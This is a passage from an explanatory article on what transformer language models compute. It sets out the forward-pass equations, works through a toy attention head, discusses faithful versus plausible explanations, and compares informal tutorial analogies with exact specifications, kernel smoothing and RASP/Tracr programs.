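# Explaining what transformers compute: exact mathematical accounts and informal descriptions

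## What a transformer computes, step by step

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors and updates those vectors layer by layer. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and it now underlies ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other large language model. Training sets the billions of numbers in such a model without anyone choosing them by hand, so what the model does needs explaining.

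Explanations of transformers are broadly either informal or exact. Informal explanations use analogies, such as saying that attention layers "look at relevant words" and that the MLP layers between them "store facts". Exact explanations start from the equations and the numbers a particular model learned, and try to state what they compute. Both kinds describe the same arithmetic, so that is explained first.

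### The forward pass

The equations below cover a decoder-only language model, which takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The notation follows the pseudocode in Phuong and Hutter's *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022). All vectors are columns. Sizes in brackets are for the 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

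A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Single letters would make the sequences very long, and a list of whole words would have no entry for a new word. Pieces of words avoid both problems. Let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary (250,624) and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the tokens of the input. The model then looks up a vector for each token and adds a vector for its position:

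$$x_i^{(0)} = W_E[:, t_i] + p_i$$

The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of length $d$ for each vocabulary entry, where $d$ is the width of the model (4,096). At these sizes, $W_E$ alone contains about a billion numbers. The vector $p_i$ is also learned. Without it, an attention layer applied to these embeddings would give the same result for any ordering of the earlier tokens.

The vector $x_i^{(0)}$ is the starting value of the residual stream at position $i$: the vector that the model keeps for each token position, and to which every layer adds its output. The model has $L$ blocks (36), each made of an attention layer and then an MLP layer. Before each of these layers comes a normalisation step, which stops the numbers from growing or shrinking out of range:

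$$N(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{s} + c$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the $d$ entries of $x$ and $s$ is their standard deviation. Each place where the step occurs has its own learned vectors $g$ and $c$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Attention is the only step that moves anything between positions. An attention layer has $H$ heads (32), and each head has four matrices of its own. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ take a vector of length $d$ down to the head's smaller size $d_h$ (128), and $W_O$ takes it back up. With $u_i = N(x_i^{(\ell-1)})$ for the normalised input to block $\ell$, a head computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

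$$q_i = W_Q u_i, \qquad k_i = W_K u_i, \qquad v_i = W_V u_i$$

It then scores position $i$ against each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_r / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad j \le i$$

This operation is a softmax. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights for each position $i$ sum to one. Later positions get no weight at all, because the model has to predict them. The weights together form the attention pattern. The head uses them to average the values, and the layer adds the results of all its heads to the stream:

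$$y_i = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h v_j^h$$

Program code usually stacks the heads' results and multiplies them once by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this equals the plain sum above, so each head can be studied as a separate addition to the stream. They also separated two jobs within a head: $A$ settles which positions matter, and the product $W_O W_V$ settles what the head writes once it has picked them. (Phuong and Hutter also add constant vectors to the queries, keys, values and outputs. One can fold these into the matrices, so they are left out here.)

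The MLP layer works on each position separately:

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = y_i + W_{\text{out}}\, \phi\big(W_{\text{in}} N(y_i) + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector to a larger hidden layer of 12,288 entries, called "neurons", $\phi$ acts on each entry, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to length $d$. In GPT-2, $\phi$ is the GELU, which multiplies a number $a$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones come out near zero. Without this nonlinearity, the layer would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

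After the last block the model normalises the stream at the final position and compares it with every vocabulary entry:

$$z = W_U N(x_n^{(L)}), \qquad P(\text{next token} = w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(z_{w'})}$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary entry. The entries of $z$, called logits, are the scores of the candidate tokens. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the forward pass again. Training adjusts the matrices, but not the form of the equations, to raise the probability of the actual next token in the training text.

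Since every layer only ever adds, the final stream is a running sum:

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(\text{attention output}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP output}_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

In their course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) take this one step further. If we hold the last normalisation at its scale for the given input, we can move $W_U$ inside the sum, which splits each logit into one contribution from each component. A good deal of work on what transformers compute depends on this split.

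### One attention head by hand

Small numbers make the head's arithmetic easier to follow. Take three tokens whose stream vectors, written sideways to save space, are $x_1 = (1, 0)$, $x_2 = (0, 1)$ and $x_3 = (1, 1)$. Leave out normalisation and position, set $d = d_h = 2$, and give the head these matrices:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

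The query at position 3 is $q_3 = W_Q x_3 = (2, -1)$. The keys equal the stream vectors because $W_K$ is the identity matrix, and $W_V$ swaps the two entries of each vector.

| Position | Key | Score with $q_3$ | Score ÷ √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.620 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.707 | 0.493 | 0.074 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.306 | (1, 1) |

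The exponentials add up to 6.634, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. Note that position 2 has a negative score and still gets a small positive weight. The weighted average of the values is

$$0.620\,(0, 1) + 0.074\,(1, 0) + 0.306\,(1, 1) = (0.380,\ 0.926)$$

$W_O$ flips the sign of the second entry, so the head's output is $(0.380, -0.926)$. Adding it to the stream gives

$$(1, 1) + (0.380, -0.926) = (1.380,\ 0.074)$$

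The head has reduced the second entry to nearly zero. The effect on the prediction depends on $W_U$. Suppose the vocabulary consists of these three tokens and $W_U$ is the transpose of the embedding matrix, as it is in some real models. Without the head, the logits at position 3 are 1, 1 and 2, and the probabilities are 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576. With the head, the logits are 1.380, 0.074 and 1.454, and the probabilities are 0.426, 0.115 and 0.459. The head therefore roughly doubles the first token's probability and halves the second's.

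The description "this head looks mostly at the first token" is accurate, since the weight on that token is 0.620, but it omits what the head does with the token. The contribution from position 1 is $0.620 \times W_O W_V x_1 = (0, -0.620)$, which subtracts 0.620 from the second entry. This can't be determined from the attention pattern alone.

### How current models depart from the textbook

The design above is roughly that of GPT-2, from 2019. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, looked from there to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, open models of 2024 and 2025, and remarked on how similar their structure still is. Most of the common changes swap one part for another, and K2-Horizon's models show the usual set:

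- Rotary positions replace $p_i$. Each head rotates its queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so that position enters a score only through the distance between the two tokens.
- RMSNorm replaces $N$. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and skips subtracting the mean.
- A gated MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}\big(\psi(W_{\text{gate}} u) \odot W_{\text{in}} u\big)$, where $u$ is the normalised input and $\psi$ is a smooth function much like the GELU. Each hidden entry is then a product of two separate readings of the stream.
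- A mixture of experts replaces one MLP with many, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In most layers of the largest K2-Horizon model the router picks 8 out of 192, and one more expert is always on. About 24 billion of the model's 376 billion parameters (leaving out embedding and unembedding) take part in processing any one token.

None of this disturbs the running sum. Some newer designs do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel copies of the residual stream and mixes them between layers:

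$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

$X_\ell$ holds the copies, $F_\ell$ is the attention or MLP layer, and the three mixing matrices depend partly on the input. Every later $B$ remixes a layer's output, so the final stream is no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs. Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026, differs even more from the standard design. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of the model's 93 layers use linear attention, which carries a fixed-size summary instead of a score for every earlier position, and its layers can also draw on the streams of earlier layers through an attention score. GPT-2's equations therefore describe these models only in part.

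### Three things an explanation may describe

Explanations of transformers have three different subjects, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The first is the architecture, meaning the equations without specific values for the matrices. Whatever is true of the architecture is true for any values. A randomly initialised model also takes weighted averages over earlier positions and adds each layer's output to the residual stream, so "attention moves information between positions" is true of both GPT-2 and a model that produces gibberish.

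Another question is what an architecture could compute, given suitable parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this question back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who in 1969 studied which functions particular networks can and cannot represent. Elhage and colleagues give a simple example, a transformer with no layers. It embeds the last token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are $W_U W_E[:, t_n]$ (leaving out position and normalisation). Because the logits depend on no other token, the model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, and we can know this without training it. Results of this kind limit what a trained model could compute, but they don't show how it computes anything. For example, a proof that some transformer could sort a list does not establish that any trained transformer sorts lists that way.

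What a particular trained model computes depends on the values of its weights. The toy head above subtracts from the second entry because of its four matrices. With other matrices, the same equations give a head that does something else.

Confusing these subjects leads to mistakes. One popular technique, the logit lens, multiplies the stream halfway through a model by $W_U$ and treats the result as the prediction so far. But adding a vector to the stream changes the input of every later layer, and so changes what those layers output, as the short technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* shows. The stream is a sum and the logits are computed from it, but that doesn't justify treating a partial sum as a partial answer.

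In the toy head, adding $(1, 0)$ to $x_3$ before the head runs changes the stream afterwards to $(2.893, -0.887)$. If the change simply carried through, the result would be $(2.380, 0.074)$. The results differ because the new vector changes the query, a key, a value and all the attention weights. The note adds that being a sum of layer outputs does little to distinguish a network with a residual stream. A network without one is also such a sum, with weight one on its last layer and zero on the rest.

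The logit lens often gives sensible tokens in trained language models. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), which studies the same kind of readout in vision transformers, proves that sensible readouts cannot be a property of all transformers and attributes them to training conditions.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation the model performs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, engineers could train a second system on justifications written by people and have it write a paragraph for each of a model's decisions. The paragraphs may be convincing even though nothing ties them to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is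 a judge who sees a prediction about reoffending next to a convincing but unfaithful explanation and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

Reading an explanation carefully does not show whether it describes how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to check it against the model by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation's helpfulness to people is also weak evidence that it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

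An explanation can also be convincing because it describes structure that is already in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* using sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal vectors into many parts, few of which are active at once. A language model described what each part responds to, then used the description to identify where the part was active. They tested trained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, particularly at the larger sizes, whereas a control that fed in fresh noise for every token scored near chance.

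The descriptions of the random models may be accurate. Random layers seem to preserve much of the structure of their input, and many parts of those models responded to just one particular token. In the trained models, the parts became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the scores did not reflect this difference. A good score is therefore not evidence of something the model learned.

Mathematical accounts can have the same problem. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure", which correctly describes how layers add their outputs. Readers who took it to mean that changes to the stream have simple, predictable effects on later layers had the wrong explanation, even though it was precise and easy to remember.

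Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability research still checks whether explanations are understandable more often than whether they are faithful, and so rewards persuasive ones. Researchers usually check faithfulness by changing parts of the model and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts, but different checks can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, on the grounds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. However, researchers can inspect every number in a transformer's forward pass, but they can't simply look up which short description of those numbers is right.

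Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. For example, the description "It attends mostly to the first token" is true of the toy head at position 2, where that token gets a weight of 0.670, and at position 3, where it gets 0.620. Changing the third vector from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$ makes the description false at position 3, because the first token's weight drops to 0.107 and the third token's weight on itself rises to 0.890.

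## The case for informal explanations

Informal explanations work best in tutorials by people who know the equations well and deliberately leave some out. In *The Illustrated Transformer*, Alammar (2018) used drawings to explain the 2017 translation model, aiming to "oversimplify things a bit". The post has featured in courses at Stanford and MIT, been translated into ten languages and grown into a book. Its main example is the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". To translate "it", a model needs to connect the word with the animal, not the street. In a trained model, Alammar found that when processing "it", one attention head put most of its weight on "the animal" and another put most of its weight on "tired".

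This example doesn't apply to the decoder-only models described above. Alammar's model has an encoder, which processes the whole source sentence at once, so the vector at "it" can include information from the later word "tired". In GPT-2, the vector at "it" contains no information from words that come after it.

Grant Sanderson makes animated mathematics videos under the name 3Blue1Brown, and Justin Sun turned the ones on transformers into written lessons. In *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) use the numbers of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but they tell readers that they made up the behaviour they describe.

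Nelson Elhage, first author on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, also wrote *Transformers for software engineers*, a tutorial on the blog Made of Bugs. It builds a transformer in code and treats each vector in the residual stream as an object with hidden contents. A program can either query the object, by taking its dot product with some vector to get a single number, or update it by adding a vector. A neuron in an MLP layer makes one query, applies the nonlinearity to the result and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the output, to the stream. The vocabulary is informal, but the code does the same arithmetic as the equations, except that Elhage leaves out positions, normalisation, constant vectors and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$.

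### The lookup analogy

The names "query", "key" and "value" suggest looking something up. A program that uses a dictionary compares a query with the stored keys and returns the value filed under the matching key. Sanderson and Sun apply this to the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest" and suppose that a head's task is to let adjectives change the nouns they describe:

- The query at "creature" stands for a question: are there any adjectives in front of me?
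- The keys at "fluffy" and "blue" stand for possible answers. They point in nearly the same direction as the query, so their dot products with it are large.
- The values at "fluffy" and "blue" stand for the change to make to "creature" if those words turn out to matter.

After the head has added its output, the vector at "creature" represents a fluffy blue creature. The softmax makes this a blended lookup, in which every key matches to some degree and the head returns a mixture of all the values. (Statisticians know this kind of average as kernel smoothing.)

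The dictionary analogy fails when no key matches the query. A dictionary lookup can indicate that a key is missing, but attention weights always sum to one. "The creature slept" has no adjective, so the weights at "creature" must still be split between "The" and "creature" itself. The head leaves the vector at "creature" nearly unchanged only if the values at those two positions produce an output near zero.

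A query also probably has no meaning of its own. If we swap $W_Q$ with $W_K$ in the toy head from the previous section, the query at position 3 changes from $(2, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$, but the three scores are still 2, −1 and 1, so the head's output stays the same. Only the product of the two matrices affects the scores. Elhage makes the same point in code, with a version of the head that has no queries, keys or values. One function takes two stream vectors and returns a score, and another takes one stream vector and returns an update. The results are identical, but the large matrix multiplications now happen for every pair of positions instead of once per position. By the formulas in the Made of Bugs post, a GPT-3 head with a full context of 2,048 tokens would need about 1,900 times as many multiplications. Computing separate queries and keys avoids that extra work, and the question-and-answer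 story is a way to remember the calculation.

### What tutorials add to the equations

The equations specify a calculation but not its purpose. Someone could work through every step of the toy head correctly and still not know why anyone would want a weighted average of value vectors.

Sanderson and Sun explain why with the word "mole", which can be an animal or a spot on the skin. Apart from position, the word starts with the same vector in every sentence, and only attention can add the context that tells the two meanings apart. They then imagine a mystery novel that ends with "Therefore the murderer was". The model computes its prediction from the last vector alone, which began as the embedding of "was". For the model to name the murderer, its layers must have moved whatever the novel reveals into that vector. Both arguments follow strictly from the architecture, so a reader could in principle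 work them out unaided from the equations, but probably wouldn't.

Analogies also give a learner something to test. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads (96 in each of 96 layers), and the equations are the same for all of them. "This head lets adjectives change nouns" is a guess about one head that could be wrong. It implies that at each noun, the head gives high weight to the adjectives before it, and that changing the adjective changes the head's output predictably. Sanderson and Sun call their example "made up", and say "Who knows" about what the same query matrix does to words that aren't nouns.

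A tutorial's informal explanation is sometimes precise enough to calculate with. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, show how an MLP layer could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. They assume that the stream has nearly perpendicular directions for the first name Michael, the last name Jordan and basketball, and that an earlier attention layer has already brought "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". One neuron's row of $W_{\text{in}}$ is the sum of the two name directions, and its constant is −1. The neuron's column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the basketball direction. They use the ReLU as the nonlinearity, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last column of the table gives the results with GPT-2's GELU instead.

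| Name in the vector | Dot product | After adding −1 | With ReLU | With GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.159 |

With the ReLU, the layer adds the basketball direction only for the full name. With the GELU, it also subtracts a little of that direction from every vector that contains neither name. Sanderson and Sun also ignore dot products above one, a simplification they point out. If some vector had a dot product of 3 with "Michael" and none with "Jordan", the neuron's output would be 2, twice its output for Michael Jordan. The informal explanation is specific enough that a learner can find these problems by hand.

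People who work on exact accounts use tutorials too. Elhage advises reading the Made of Bugs post alongside a traditional presentation and recommends *The Illustrated Transformer*, including to people who plan to do interpretability research. Elhage thinks one needs several pictures of the same object. The embedding, for instance, is both a matrix and a table of vectors, and "true fluency requires being able to hold both perspectives". The best defence of analogies is probably that they don't compete with the equations if the learner can go back and forth between the two.

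Translations, course listings and praise for clarity don't measure how much people learn from informal explanations. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, called Sanderson's video on attention "by far the clearest explanation" of the topic, but that doesn't show how much viewers learned. Measuring that would require testing people afterwards, for example on whether they can predict how a head's output changes when one token changes.

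### Wishful mnemonics

The oldest objection to this way of talking is about names. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that assume a program does what it is meant to do. In the main passage, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, above all the researcher. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. He also accepted names that describe the procedure, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes himself, according to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a blog post named after his paper.

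"Attention" is an obvious candidate for the list. The usual reply is that a name does no harm once someone has defined it. Mathematicians call some numbers "imaginary" without confusion, and an attention weight of 0.620 is just as well defined. *The Illustrated Transformer* treats queries, keys and values the same way, calling them "abstractions" and telling readers that the calculation contains nearly everything they need to know about them.

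Mitchell rejects a version of this reply, that such words are "simply shorthand" among people who know better. The shorthand misleads the public and journalists, and it can unconsciously influence how experts think about their own systems.

The tutorials partly support Mitchell. Alammar writes, "Clearly the word at this position will have the highest softmax score", but the equations don't imply this. At position 3, the toy head gives the first token about twice as much weight as the third. Even if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ were equal, so that a token's query and key were the same vector, another token with a longer key in the same direction would score higher. We can't tell what led to the slip, but the everyday meaning of "relevant" makes it an easy one to make, since a word seems obviously relevant to itself.

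Tutorials also use other terms inconsistently. In standard usage, which Alammar follows, the position with the query attends to the position with the key, so "creature" attends to "fluffy". Sanderson and Sun use the phrase in the opposite direction. Elhage uses "query" for a single dot product with the stream, whereas a query in an attention head is a vector of such numbers. The Made of Bugs post also describes rotary positions as acting on keys and values, when they act on queries and keys. These slips are minor, but a reader needs the equations to correct them.

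So the reply to McDermott works unless people draw a conclusion from the name that the definition doesn't support. Readers can check for this by replacing the name with the definition and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

### Four sentences checked against the equations

**Attention finds relevant words.** This description is exact in one respect, since a head gives some positions more weight than others. "Finds" is loose because the head doesn't select anything. At the end of a 2,048-token text, it gives all 2,048 positions a positive weight. "Words" is loose because, after the first layer, the vector at "animal" also contains information from other positions, so a high weight there isn't necessarily a weight on the word "animal". If "relevant" means "has a high score", the description is true by definition, even for a model with random parameters. If it means that the word matters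 to the model's answer, only experiments on trained models can settle whether the description is true, and researchers have disputed the results.

How many jobs a trained head has is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from head to head. Heads are separate in the equations, but nothing there limits a head to one job. Suppose half of the entries in a head's queries and keys match nouns with adjectives, and the other half match pronouns with names. The score is the sum of both halves, so the head would do one thing at nouns and another at pronouns. One job can also be split between two heads. If both have the original head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and each has half of its $W_O$, together they do exactly what the original head did.

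Teaching material often describes the vector at a position as the word's meaning, which is loose for the starting vector and misleading for later layers. Purdue University's *Notebook 1*, written for graduate students, describes an embedding as a vector that "encodes its meaning", where "its" refers to the token. The starting vector is the same for both kinds of mole and may belong to only a piece of a word. In the mystery novel, the last vector has to favour the murderer's name, which has little to do with the meaning of "was". Finding out exactly what a trained model's vectors represent halfway through takes experiments.

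**MLP layers store facts.** The basketball example proves that an MLP layer could do this, given the right directions and weights. MLP layers also have plenty of room for facts, since Sanderson and Sun count about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in them. But "store" is loose even in their own example, because the fact also depends on attention and $W_U$. The neuron is useless unless attention has first brought the two names together, and the basketball direction only becomes a prediction through $W_U$.

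Whether trained models store facts this way is an empirical question, and Sanderson and Sun acknowledge that their example differs from a real model. They cite work by Google DeepMind researchers that located facts about athletes mainly in the MLP layers but did not fully explain the mechanism. They add that a single neuron very rarely represents one clean feature such as Michael Jordan. A possible reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

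Sanderson's video illustrated this with 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, all apparently within one degree of perpendicular to each other. The written lesson retracts the demonstration because the code had let a few pairs end up almost parallel, where the plot hid them. Sanderson now thinks such an arrangement is impossible. The Welch bound, a standard result, confirms this, since at least one pair among that many vectors in 100 dimensions must be more than five degrees from perpendicular. The general claim is still correct, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions does grow exponentially with the dimension. According to the lesson, well over 40 billion fit into GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions at a looser tolerance of five degrees. This figure follows from the geometry of the space and doesn't show how many of those directions a trained model uses.

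## The case for exact specifications and programs

A reader needs an exact description to correct a loose sentence about transformers, and in 2022 such descriptions were hard to find. Phuong and Hutter complained that descriptions were "usually graphical, verbal, partial, or incremental", and they knew of no published pseudocode (a complete algorithm written for people to read) for any version of the design. Some papers of over a hundred pages spent only a few lines of prose on the model. Many presented a model as a change to an earlier one without precisely stating either the change or the earlier model. Some also left out what the experimenters had fed into the model.

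Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode for a GPT model, including training and text generation, takes fewer than 50 lines, compared with 2,000 for a self-contained program in C. They give several reasons for writing it. Engineers can build a model from it without deciphering someone else's code, and people who design a variant can copy it and mark what they changed. Theorists need a complete definition before they can prove anything. Turning code into pseudocode can also expose mistakes in the code, as it did for an earlier learning algorithm that Hutter worked on. The literature still left some details ambiguous after their paper appeared, and *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (2024) mentions that its authors sometimes had to read source code to settle them.

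An exact account can also give reasons. Turner (2023), in *An Introduction to Transformers*, builds up attention in steps, most of which fix a problem with the step before:

1. Replace each position's vector with a weighted average of the vectors at all positions.
2. Compute the weights from the input, with a softmax over the dot products between the vectors. The weights now depend on everything in the vectors, including content that has nothing to do with which positions matter to each other.
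3. Multiply the vectors by a matrix first, so that only some of their features count. The scores are still symmetric, so "tool" matches "caulking iron" exactly as well as "caulking iron" matches "tool".
4. Use two different matrices, one for queries and one for keys.

Turner adds that the fourth step may not be needed, knowing of no experimental evidence for it.

Exact accounts contain mistakes too. Turner writes that irrelevant positions get a weight of 0, which a softmax never produces. Bob Carpenter wrote a shorter version for GPT-2 alone, *Simple pseudocode for transformer decoding a la GPT*. He corrected the draft twice, first for a wrong variable and then for the width of the value vectors, and a reader later noticed an unmatched bracket. But readers can find mistakes like these because every step has a definite right answer.

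### Attention as kernel smoothing

Complete equations can still leave a capable reader puzzled. The statistician Cosma Shalizi had worked with neural networks since the early 1990s and read the 2017 transformer paper carefully several times. In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), Shalizi reports following the mathematics but not understanding what attention was supposed to do. Several tutorials didn't help, but Percy Liang's lecture notes did, and Shalizi then recognised attention as a method statisticians have known since 1964.

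The method estimates an unknown function from examples. Suppose we know the outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and want to guess the output for a new input $x_o$. We could copy the output of the most similar known input, or average the outputs of the few most similar ones. E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed averaging all of them, with more weight on the more similar ones:

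$$\hat{y}(x_o) = \sum_{j} \frac{K(x_j, x_o)}{\sum_{r} K(x_r, x_o)}\, y_j$$

The kernel $K$ is a measure of similarity that is never negative. Now let the new input be the vector at position $i$, let the known inputs be the vectors at positions up to $i$, and choose

$$K(x_j, x_i) = \exp\left(\frac{(W_K x_j)^\top (W_Q x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad y_j = W_V x_j$$

The result is exactly the weighted average of values that an attention head computes. In the toy head, the kernel values at position 3 are 4.113, 0.493 and 2.028, as listed in the "Exponential" column.

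Shalizi credits Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) with the first published statement of this, in *Transformer Dissection*. They admit that attention is a kernel only in a loose sense. A proper kernel is symmetric, whereas swapping two positions in an attention head usually changes the score. Models they trained with symmetric kernels gave similar results, which fits Turner's doubt about separate query and key matrices. Treating attention as a kernel also led them to vary its parts one at a time, and they found that models did better when the values contained no position information.

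The match is closer if every query $q$ and key $k$ has length one. Then $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert k - q \rVert^2 = 1 - k^\top q$, so a larger dot product means a smaller distance, and the attention weights are those of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, start from this equivalence and replace the Gaussian with kernels that fall to zero beyond some distance, so the resulting heads give distant keys a weight of exactly zero.

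Shalizi doesn't expect the kernel view to help everyone more than the dictionary analogy does. A statistician who smooths data has observed the outputs and knows which function they are estimating, but a transformer computes the "outputs" itself, and the formula doesn't show what a particular head treats as similar. The weights are also not unique, since one can change the embedding vectors and adjust the query and key matrices so that every score stays the same. Still, Shalizi learned what kind of operation attention is from the name of a familiar method, after the original equations and the tutorials had both failed to make it clear. This is one person's experience, but it is evidence against bare equations as much as against loose analogies.

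### Transformers as programs

A computer scientist might prefer a program to a formula. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language called RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer:

- Elementwise operations, such as adding two sequences, act on each position separately, like an MLP layer.
- `select` compares a query at each position with the keys at all positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The marks correspond to an attention pattern with equal weight on every selected position.
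- `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions, or simply copies the value if there is only one.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues modelled encoders, so a position may also select later positions. This program reverses its input:

```
share   = aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
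n       = 1 / share
flip    = select(indices, n - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Here is what it computes for the input "hey":

| Quantity | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | h | e | y |
| 1 at the first position, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `share`, the average over all positions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| `n`, the length of the input | 3 | 3 | 3 |
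| Query, `n - indices - 1` | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Token at the selected position | y | e | h |

A head can only average, so the program computes the length indirectly, from the fraction of the sequence that a single position makes up. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head, and the second uses the result of the first, so the program needs two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues trained models of that size to reverse sequences, and the models averaged 99.9% accuracy. With one layer, the average fell to 23.1%, and doubling the heads in that layer raised it only to 41.2%.

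In a longer program, from a tutorial also called *Thinking Like Transformers*, Sasha Rush adds two numbers of any length in six layers. For 683 + 345, the column sums are 9, 12 and 8. The 12 produces a carry into the column on its left. A column that sums to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one, so the program marks the 9 as undecided and fills it in from its neighbour. The program processes all columns at once. Rush's version of the language sums where RASP averages, so the program may really need up to twice as many layers.

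Weiss and colleagues worked out the layers and heads for a program but not the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that also produces the weights. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP layer and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into a head, and it gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1, and a head averages the marks. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and the compiler labels each one with its purpose.

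Researchers use compiled models mainly to test interpretability tools, because the right answer is known in advance. But these models are not typical transformers. They have no normalisation, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that their heads attend only to the selected positions and they often have more layers than they need. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

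### What transformers can express and learn

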